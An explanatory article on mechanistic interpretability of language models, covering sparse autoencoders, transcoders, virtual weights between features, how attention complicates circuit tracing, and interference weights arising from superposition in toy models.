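# Sparse dictionary features and the problem of reading a language model's weights as a whole

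## Features, dictionaries, and local versus global explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its answers. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every text the model processes. A model can have many billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out all its weights, but nobody can tell what the model will do by looking at them.

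Sparse dictionary methods are one attempt to make a model's weights readable. They split the model's internal activity into features, each of which is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "this text is about Texas". Researchers can then rewrite the weights as connections between features. A full list of those connections would in principle describe the model's computation on every possible input, but the list is far too long, many of its entries mean nothing, and it leaves out a part of the model that does some of the computation. So researchers mostly explain the model's computation on selected prompts, one at a time.

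### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream is a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. The stream can be a few hundred numbers wide in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token that might come next.

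In between, each layer makes two additions to the stream. Writing x for the vector at one position:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. A head does two separable jobs. It computes an attention pattern, which sets how much each position up to the current one contributes, and it copies a fixed linear transformation of the vectors at those positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. A common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The function's outputs are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four neurons for every dimension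 of the stream.

Because the stream is a plain sum, whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless something in between cancels it. This lets us describe a fixed connection, or "virtual weight", between two parts of the model many layers apart.

### Why neurons are the wrong units

In some image-recognition networks, many neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout, which makes neurons an obvious thing to study. Neurons in language models are often harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from seeing it fire.

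The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are *almost* at right angles. If each feature takes one of these directions, the features overlap slightly, and when one is active the others appear faintly active too. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because they are rarely active together.

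Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. A typical one squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

A network with two dimensions, trained on five features that are usually all active, represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. If the features are sparse, the network also stores extra ones at overlapping angles. This never happens without the ReLU, however sparse the features are, because the ReLU filters out the faint false activity that the overlap causes.

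The claim that large language models do the same is an inference from these toy models, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how well the results generalise. The inference is plausible, though, because a language model has facts about people who appear less than once in a million tokens, and giving each of them a dedicated neuron would be inefficient.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition so that they could read its neurons directly. They gave up because neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the model's average loss (its prediction error) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors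 the polysemantic neuron. The remaining option was to take an ordinary model and find its features afterwards.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this for one place in a model. It takes an activation vector x from that place and computes a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

This is the encoder. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of directions, one direction dᵢ for each feature:

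x̂ = b_dec + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts the matrices and the bias terms b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the other term penalizes feature activity, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with so many features could copy its input to its output without learning anything informative. The full set of learned features is called the dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, then give it a label.

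Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activation vectors, and produced dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and that choice affects which features they find. About a year and a half later, using much larger dictionaries, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts for *Circuit Tracing* that a model completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the dictionary grew. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and that question still matters when counting features.

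### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

One SAE can give the features present before an MLP, and another can give the features present after it, but neither describes how the MLP computes the later features from the earlier ones. That computation passes through many nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the link between an earlier feature and a later one changes from input to input.

A transcoder replaces the step itself. It has nearly the same form as an SAE, with an encoder, a decoder and a price on activity, but its target is different. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

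z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and train it to minimise ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x is the MLP's input and ‖z‖₁ is the summed feature activity. An SAE tries to return what it received. A transcoder tries to return what the MLP *would have produced*. Every feature then has an encoder vector, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder vector, which is what it writes to the stream. Both are fixed once training ends, and so is the match between one feature's decoder and a later feature's encoder.

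This gain would matter little if transcoder features were harder to understand than SAE features. To test this, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model. They shuffled the features and judged each one without knowing its origin. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, could make no sense of one transcoder feature and four SAE features, and were unsure about the remaining eight of each kind. With samples of 50, this is effectively a tie, and transcoders only had to match SAEs for the gain to be useful.

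Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went on to use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read from the residual stream at one layer, as before, but each feature has a separate decoder for that layer's MLP output and for the output of every later MLP. With a⁽¹⁾, a⁽²⁾ and so on for the feature activations at each layer, the CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

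ŷ⁽ℓ⁾ = W⁽¹→ℓ⁾a⁽¹⁾ + W⁽²→ℓ⁾a⁽²⁾ + … + W⁽ℓ→ℓ⁾a⁽ℓ⁾

Training the CLT minimises the total error over all layers plus a penalty on feature activity. The purpose is to shorten chains of features. On a prompt that sets up the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders found a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, each boosting the next. The CLT collapsed them into features at the first layer, which is easier to read but possibly less accurate. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and if the original model works that way, the CLT hides this.

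Swapping a model's MLPs for transcoders gives a replacement model, a rough approximation that researchers study in place of the original. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model, using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The CLT's reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The replacement model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million features. About 235 were active per token, fewer than one in 100,000, and the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

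Even a CLT that matched every MLP output perfectly on its training text could compute those outputs differently from the original model, and could be wrong on unfamiliar text. Anything someone learns from a replacement model's weights is therefore first a fact about the replacement model, and may not be true of the original.

Researchers outside the large companies can now do this work without paying to train the dictionaries. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) accompanied a free release of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

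### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes what a model did on one input. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their attribution graph, a diagram of which active features influenced which others on that prompt, shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate Texas step on this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues claim only that such findings are "existence proofs".

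A global explanation is meant to hold for all inputs, or all inputs of a stated kind. Dunefsky and colleagues read a modest one from the weights of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They multiplied a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix, which gives the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on that feature. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The feature evidently responds to Eastern European surnames, most of them Polish, and finding this out did not require running the model on any text. The reading covers only the direct route from token to feature, so it leaves out anything that attention heads bring in from other words.

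The same paper uses Polish surnames to explain why one input cannot support a general claim. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a Polish-surname feature switches on some later feature. English surnames might switch it on too, and in other sentences the Polish-surname feature might be active while the later one stays off. The experiment tests neither possibility, and averaging over many sentences helps only with sentences like those in the sample.

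The distinction between local and global explanations is older than feature dictionaries. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) apply it to LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining the decisions of machine-learning systems. LIME makes small changes to one input and fits a simple model around that one decision, so it is strictly local. SHAP estimates how much each part of the input contributes and can give both local and global explanations. But both tools only relate inputs to outputs and do not describe the mechanism in between.

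The difference between local and global explanations matters a great deal when checking whether a model is safe. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim one would like to make. Machine learning normally measures average performance over a known range of inputs, and a model with an excellent average can still fail disastrously on an input that nobody tried. Explanations of a few hundred prompts have the same weakness. They can show that a model behaves in a certain way, but not that it never does, because it may behave that way on a prompt that nobody has examined.

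Elhage and colleagues had already proposed a way round this in their paper on superposition. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make statements about "all features" and so cover behaviour that no test had revealed. Elhage and colleagues saw that a useful claim would be that the model's deception features play no part in certain circuits, rather than that it has none, since any model that understands the world needs some representation of deception. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that carries out a behaviour, so a list of features alone is not enough to support such a claim. Olah calls the idea "vague" and "highly speculative", which seems fair, but no number of local explanations could support a statement about all features.

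### A network whose weights people have read

Finished global accounts exist for some very small networks. The best known is from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions and learned to answer the rest almost perfectly.

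The weights turned out to implement a piece of trigonometry:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle, turning a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does so for a handful of frequencies w.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two inputs through the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and its counterpart for the sine.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. Adding up the frequencies makes the waves reinforce each other there and largely cancel everywhere else.

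The network used five frequencies. A sine and a cosine for each make ten directions, which together approximate the matrix that maps neurons to logits with an error of under 0.55 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues then tested this explanation by ablation, removing parts to see what changed. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts left out of the explanation were doing slight harm. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

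Success looks roughly like that, with an algorithm stated in a few lines, derived from the weights, and checked against every possible input. As Nanda and colleagues point out, reaching this explanation took a great deal of manual work on a network with one task and one circuit. The explanation doesn't automatically transfer even to closely related networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same task.

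Networks that multiply modulo a prime took longer to understand. Under the same Fourier transform, they seemed to use every frequency at once, which researchers took as a sign of a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the apparent mess to the choice of transform. In the version of the Fourier transform that suits multiplication, the embedding is sparse again, the neurons group by frequency, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition using logarithms. Mathematics supplies the terms in which these weights look orderly, but nobody knows such terms beforehand for a language model, so researchers have to use a learned dictionary with millions of entries instead.

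## Weights between features, and the part played by attention

A dictionary is only a list of directions. To describe a computation, researchers also need to know how strongly each feature affects each later one. With transcoders, they can calculate much of this from the weights, without running the model on any text.

### The virtual weight between two features

Take a source feature in an early layer and a target feature in a later layer, both at the same token position. When the source is active with strength a, the transcoder adds the vector a × d to the residual stream, where d is the source's decoder vector. The stream is a running sum, so this vector is still part of it when the target's layer reads it. The target then takes the inner product of the stream with its own encoder vector e, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The inner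 product with a sum is the sum of the inner products, so the source's share of the target's input is

a × (d · e)

The number d · e is the virtual weight. In a cross-layer transcoder the source writes a different vector to each MLP's output from its own layer onwards, and the target can read only those that reach the stream before its own layer's MLP runs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up those decoder vectors first. For a source in layer m and a target in layer n,

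V = (d⁽ᵐ⁾ + d⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ + … + d⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾) · e

Here is an example with a stream only two numbers wide. A source in layer 1 writes (2, 1) to the output of layer 1's MLP, (1, −1) to layer 2's and (0, 5) to layer 3's. The target is in layer 3 and has the encoder vector (0.5, 2). The (0, 5) arrives too late to matter, and the other two vectors add up to (3, 0), so

V = 3 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1.5

Suppose the virtual weight from a source feature to a target feature is fixed at 1.5, and the target has a bias of −5 and receives no other input. If the source's activation is 4, it adds 6 to the target's input, which brings the total to 1, so the target is active. If the source's activation is only 2, it adds 3, the total is −2, and the ReLU leaves the target at zero.

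Weights can also be negative. A source whose decoder vectors added up to (1, −1) would have a weight of −1.5 and would inhibit the target. A weight is exactly zero only when the two vectors are perpendicular, which almost never happens with learned vectors, so nearly every pair of features in different layers has some connection.

Real transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, dividing it by a number that depends on the stream's size. This scales all the connections into a layer by the same factor, so their relative strengths don't change. When Ameisen and colleagues study a prompt, they hold the divisor fixed at its value on that prompt.

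### Why SAEs do not give fixed weights

It was Dunefsky and colleagues who introduced this way of analysing circuits with transcoders, and they showed exactly where SAEs on either side of an MLP fall short. Let z be the activation of a feature before the MLP and z′ the activation of one after it. A standard estimate of the first feature's contribution to the second multiplies z by the rate at which z′ changes with it:

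z × ∂z′/∂z = z × (∂z′/∂y) × (∂y/∂z)

Here y is the MLP's output. The first factor, z, depends on the input, which is harmless. The problem is that ∂y/∂z does too, because the MLP's neurons switch on and off according to everything else in the residual stream.

The strength of a connection between two features can vary from text to text, even when it runs through a single neuron. Suppose the neuron outputs ReLU(u), and the earlier feature adds its activation z to u. On a text where the other inputs add up to 2, raising z from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 2 to 3. On a text where they add up to −5, the same change leaves the output at 0. The connection therefore has a strength of 1 on the first text and 0 on the second, and a real MLP has thousands of such neurons between each pair of features. Researchers can average the strength over many texts, but they can't tell from the average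 how much the connection mattered on any one of them.

With transcoders, an earlier feature contributes its activation times the virtual weight to a later feature's input. Dunefsky and colleagues call the activation the input-dependent part and the weight the input-invariant part. The nonlinearity is now inside the features, each of which applies one ReLU to its total input. Only addition takes place between one feature's decoder and the next feature's encoder. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the same point at about the same time, that with SAEs and transcoders in place, the model's computation becomes strictly linear except for the calculation of attention patterns.

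This factorisation made a global account of the model look possible. Multiplying the fixed weights by a prompt's activations helps explain that prompt, but a researcher can also try to explain the whole model by reading the fixed weights alone.

### How many connections there are

For the 30 million features in the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary, the number of pairs is

30,000,000 × 29,999,999 / 2 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁴

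or 450 trillion. This is an upper limit, because features in the same layer don't feed each other, but that hardly helps. If the features were spread evenly over 20 layers, leaving out the same-layer pairs would remove only 5 per cent.

At two bytes per weight, the full table would take up 900 terabytes, or 45 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. At four bytes it would take up 1.8 petabytes. A large company could store that easily, but it wouldn't need to, because a computer can calculate any single entry from the two features' vectors when needed. The real problem is reading the table, which would take a person about 14 million years at one connection per second without breaks.

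Adding features is an obvious way to reduce a dictionary's reconstruction error, but doubling the number of features quadruples the number of pairs in the table of weights. Many of the entries are also meaningless, since two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. And the table covers only one of the ways features affect each other.

### Three routes from one feature to another

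On a given prompt, a source feature can influence a target by three routes, which Ameisen and colleagues set out as follows:

- Direct: the source writes to the stream and the target reads it at the same position. The strength is the source's activation times the virtual weight.
- Through attention: one or more attention heads copy what the source wrote, usually to a later position, and the target reads the copy.
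- Through other features: the source helps to activate features in the layers between, and those act on the target.

When one feature influences another through features in between, no new weights are needed, because each step of the chain is either direct or goes through attention. But multiplying the weights along a chain does not give the strength of the whole chain, because a feature in the middle passes nothing on if it stays below its threshold.

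Attention does need something new. Let M be the matrix of the fixed linear transformation that a head applies to whatever it copies. The source's contribution through one head is then

(source's activation) × (attention from the target's position to the source's) × (e · Md)

The last factor is a fixed number, just like a virtual weight. In the example above, suppose a head in layer 3 swaps the two coordinates of whatever it copies. The source's (3, 0) becomes (0, 3), and its inner product with (0.5, 2) is 6. With an activation of 4, the source adds 24 to the target's input if the head gives its position full attention, 12 if it gives half, and nothing if it gives none. So we can't tell from the weight alone whether the connection has any effect, because that also depends on where the head attends.

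Only attention heads move information between positions, so if two features are active on different words, all of the influence between them goes through attention, and the direct virtual weight is irrelevant. A table of 450 trillion direct weights would describe only the influence between features at the same position.

### Why attention has no fixed weight

A head decides where to attend by comparing two vectors. The query vector comes from the stream at the position that receives information, and the key vector comes from the stream at a position that might supply it. With q and k for the streams at these two positions, the attention score is

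score = qᵀ W k

where W is a fixed matrix for that head. The head then converts its scores for all the available positions into shares that add up to one, so a high score at one position takes attention away from the others. Researchers call this part of the head its QK circuit, for query and key. The part that copies information is the OV circuit, for output and value.

The attention score depends on the product of q and k, so a feature at the key position has no effect on it alone. The feature raises or lowers the score depending on which features are at the query position, and how much attention the key position receives also depends on the rest of the text. The strength of a connection through attention therefore depends on at least four features: the source, the target, and the query and key features that determine whether the head attends from the target's position to the source's.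 With 30 million features, each head has up to 9 × 10¹⁴ query–key pairs.

Heads also compose, meaning one head can read information that an earlier head has moved. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that the number of possible paths between two features therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information has 13 options at each layer, because it can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream. Across ten layers, that makes 13¹⁰ paths, or about 138 billion, for a single pair of features.

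Ameisen and colleagues dealt with this by freezing the attention patterns. They ran the model on a prompt, recorded how much each head attended to each position, and treated those values as constants. Everything between features is then linear, and the attribution graph correctly shows what information moved from one word to another, though it doesn't explain why the information moved.

For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that the word mostly affects where the heads attend, which their method cannot detect. Their follow-up experiments couldn't detect it either, because they also kept the attention patterns frozen.

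Freezing attention is still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does it in the same way, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that graphs built this way do not explain the routing of attention.

### Two prompts where the interesting step disappears

Freezing attention does little harm when the hard part of a task happens in the MLPs, and Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose case studies of that kind. But they also found many prompts where freezing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless", and they describe two of them in detail.

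The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier word connect directly to features that promote saying "Sally". This correctly shows that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text, but it doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to that word rather than to others, such as "visiting" or "sad".

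Researchers already knew the likely answer from much smaller models. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by attending to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word and promoting it again. Here it would attend to "Sally" because that word came just after "Aunt". Older methods had explained this in a two-layer model, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own failure to explain it might count as a regression.

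The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". In the graph, this answer comes from features that are active on tokens following "(B)", but the graph doesn't show how the model picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues also found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and experiments showed that these were crucial. The researchers guessed that heads attend to whichever option carries these features, but they couldn't check this using the graph.

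Induction is simple enough that a person can guess the mechanism without a graph. In the multiple-choice case, the missing step is what needs explaining. Any global account that used only the weights between features would have the same gap, because a table of direct weights doesn't even record where the heads attended, as freezing attention on a prompt does.

### Explaining attention by pairs of features

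Four months later, Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a way to fill the gap. They train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that the stream at any position becomes a sum of feature vectors, plus a bias and a leftover error. They substitute these sums for q and k in the formula for the attention score and multiply out. Each pair of features contributes one term:

(query feature's activation) × (key feature's activation) × (uᵀWv)

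where u and v are the two features' vectors. Together with the terms for the bias and the error, these add up exactly to the score. A researcher can sort them by size and read the largest. As with virtual weights, each term splits into a fixed number and some activations, except that there are now two activations.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads to look at, so they calculated how much of each edge in the graph each head carried. The exponential number of paths would normally make this impractical, but with features at every layer, each edge crosses only one layer and can pass through only one head at a time.

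Applied to the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method shows two steps:

1. On the word "Sally", certain heads attend back to "Aunt". The main cause is a match between "first name" features on "Sally" and features for titles that precede a name, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads copy over the information that the previous word was "Aunt".
2. On the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". They favor names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

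Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only in the input to the relevant heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and began to predict generic names for aunts. This is good evidence because the name was still there for the heads to copy. But they had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers compensate. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many interventions were enough.

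On the multiple-choice question, the heads that mattered always attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to option A or C changed the model's answer, which supports the earlier guess. But Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the "correct answer" features become active on 1945, because error terms hid the inputs from other words. How the model recalls the date is therefore still mostly unexplained.

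The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether a banana is red. In both cases, similar features on "banana" feed into the answer, but different attention heads carry them. One group of heads attends from the color to the banana when the two fit together, and another group does so when they clash. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear sign of that. They flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No" by adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one only in what these heads read at the color's position. The same heads distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

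A list of connections between features could not have shown this, since the connections start from much the same features in both cases. The banana result is also one of the few in this work that applies beyond single prompts. Kamath and colleagues analysed the fixed matrix W of these heads, which can be done without a prompt or even a dictionary. They found that its eigenvalues, which summarise how it stretches or flips vectors, are mostly positive for the heads that respond to a fit and mostly negative for those that respond to a clash.

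Otherwise the method explains one prompt at a time. It breaks down attention scores, but a head's final attention pattern depends on competition between positions, so a researcher has to look by hand for the features that kept the head from attending elsewhere. A single score can also have several independent causes. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue", "Mary" features match features for the word after "Mary", and separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Kamath and colleagues call even this two-part explanation a dramatic oversimplification. They also expect that, on a wider range of text, a head does jobs besides the one it does on the prompt they studied.

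The method also has a more serious drawback. By using SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, Kamath and colleagues gave up linear connections through the MLPs, which brings back the problem that Dunefsky and colleagues had solved. Kamath and colleagues had tried two designs that avoid this problem, one replacing the attention layers and the other adding SAEs on the attention layers' outputs. In both, errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs. So, at least with these tools, they could explain attention on a prompt only by giving up the fixed weights between features.

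Other researchers have tried to make the query–key pairs more manageable. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, and can show how much of a score those parts leave unexplained. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to find individual features that steer the next layer's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 so that its heads attend to less, after which 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs accounted for the same share of the connections in a graph.

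### Replacing the attention layers

Transcoders made MLPs readable by replacing them, and the same idea may work for attention. It is worth trying because a model's heads may be the wrong units to interpret, just as its neurons are. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) argues that models store attention behaviors in superposition, with several behaviors sharing one head and single behaviors spread over many. It cites an earlier attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90 per cent of them.

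Their replacement is called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. It swaps the few heads in a layer for thousands of much simpler ones, trained together to reproduce the original layer's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each layer has 32 heads, and Lorsa replaces them with about 32,000, of which only the 128 most active at each position contribute. Each Lorsa head reads a single number from every position it attends to:

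z = Σⱼ Aⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the stream at position j, Aⱼ is the attention that the position receives, and w is a fixed vector. The head then writes z times another fixed vector to the stream. A Lorsa head is therefore much like a transcoder feature. It reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so it has ordinary virtual weights to the features before and after it.

The attention Aⱼ is still the difficult part. When He and colleagues shrank the part of each head that compares queries with keys, performance dropped significantly, so they kept it at its original size, 128 dimensions in Llama, rather than reducing it to one direction in the query and one in the key. They saved parameters by letting groups of 128 Lorsa heads share the same QK circuit. They suggest that the condition for attending may involve many dimensions at once. If so, no replacement of this kind will reduce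 that condition to a single fixed weight.

Lorsa heads are often easy to interpret. When Llama solves "36+62=", three heads together pick out 36. One responds to first numbers from 27 to 43, one to first numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three. In an automated test on a smaller model, Lorsa heads scored higher than SAE features in 6 comparisons, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. He and colleagues found that about a quarter of Lorsa heads correspond to behavior spread over several of the original heads, and for that behavior, looking at the original heads one by one would be misleading.

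If researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa, every major part of the model has a readable substitute. Lin, Jin and colleagues did this for Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), and believe they were the first to do it for a whole transformer. Three chess players rated how consistent the features were on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the network's own neurons 2.05. The Lorsa score is probably an underestimate, because the players saw only where each Lorsa feature was active and not which squares it attended to. Chess also allows stricter checks than language does, because a program can work out which squares a bishop attacks. One Lorsa feature was labelled "squares that the player's own bishop can reach", and 98.7 per cent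 of the squares on which it was active fit that description. To explain a move, though, Lin, Jin and colleagues still suppress features one at a time in a particular position, so the explanation is local to that position.

The first language model to get this treatment in public was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced an online tool that draws attribution graphs for it, using what OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, calls a complete replacement model. The tool's graphs show Lorsa features next to transcoder features, and clicking a Lorsa feature brings up the query and key features that made it attend where it did. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the tool, lists a dictionary of about 16,000 Lorsa features for one of the model's layers, with 64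 active at a time.

In principle, the complete replacement model keeps the fixed weights through the MLPs and also explains attention. Kamath and colleagues could not do both. But the announcement gives no figures for how closely the complete replacement matches the original model. Those figures matter because Anthropic turned away from replacing attention when errors built up across the layers, and a complete replacement model has twice as many places for errors to enter as one that replaces only the MLPs.

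## Why unrelated features have large weights between them

A large virtual weight between two features can have no effect in practice, even when the connection doesn't involve attention. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their 18-layer research model, calculated all the weights into and out of them, and checked which pairs of features were ever active on the same token in about 150 million tokens of text. A significant proportion of the largest one in a million positive weights joined features that were never active together. Those weights almost certainly had no effect on that text. They call the result suggestive rather than conclusive, because a larger sample might have shown some of those pairs active together.

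Researchers call a weight like this an interference weight. It is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior and exists only because features share dimensions. A network small enough to calculate by hand is the easiest place to see where such weights come from.

### Five features in two dimensions

This network compresses five features into two numbers and estimates the original five from them, using the formula from the earlier toy models, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When Elhage and colleagues trained it on equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, the features' directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart.

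The weight from one feature to another's output is the inner product of their two directions. If the directions have length 1, that is the cosine of the angle between them:

- from a feature to itself: cos 0° = 1
- to either of its neighbors: cos 72° = 0.31
- to either of the two features further away: cos 144° = −0.81

The weights from feature 1 to the five outputs are therefore

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

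and the other features have the same numbers in a shifted order. For perfect copying they should be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), because no feature is supposed to affect another. Instead, all 20 of the unwanted weights are non-zero, and half of them are almost as large as the real ones.

More training would not remove the unwanted weights. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squares of all the weights must add up to at least n²/m, which is 12.5 here. The squares of the five real weights add up to 5, which leaves at least 7.5 for the unwanted ones. In the pentagon, the squares of the unwanted weights add up to exactly 7.5, the lowest possible total.

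The network still works despite this interference because of the ReLU and because the features are sparse. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the ReLU turns the two −0.81s into zeros, so the negative interference causes no error. The ReLU leaves the two 0.31s unchanged. A bias of −0.31 would cancel them, but it would also cut the correct output to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks combine a slight negative bias with directions slightly longer than 1, which make up for the reduced output.

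The problem is bigger when two features are active at once. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active with a strength of 1, and ignore the bias. Each gets an output of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, gets the largest output, 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. This kind of mistake is rare, because if each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active on only 2.3 per cent of inputs, compared with about 20 per cent for exactly one.

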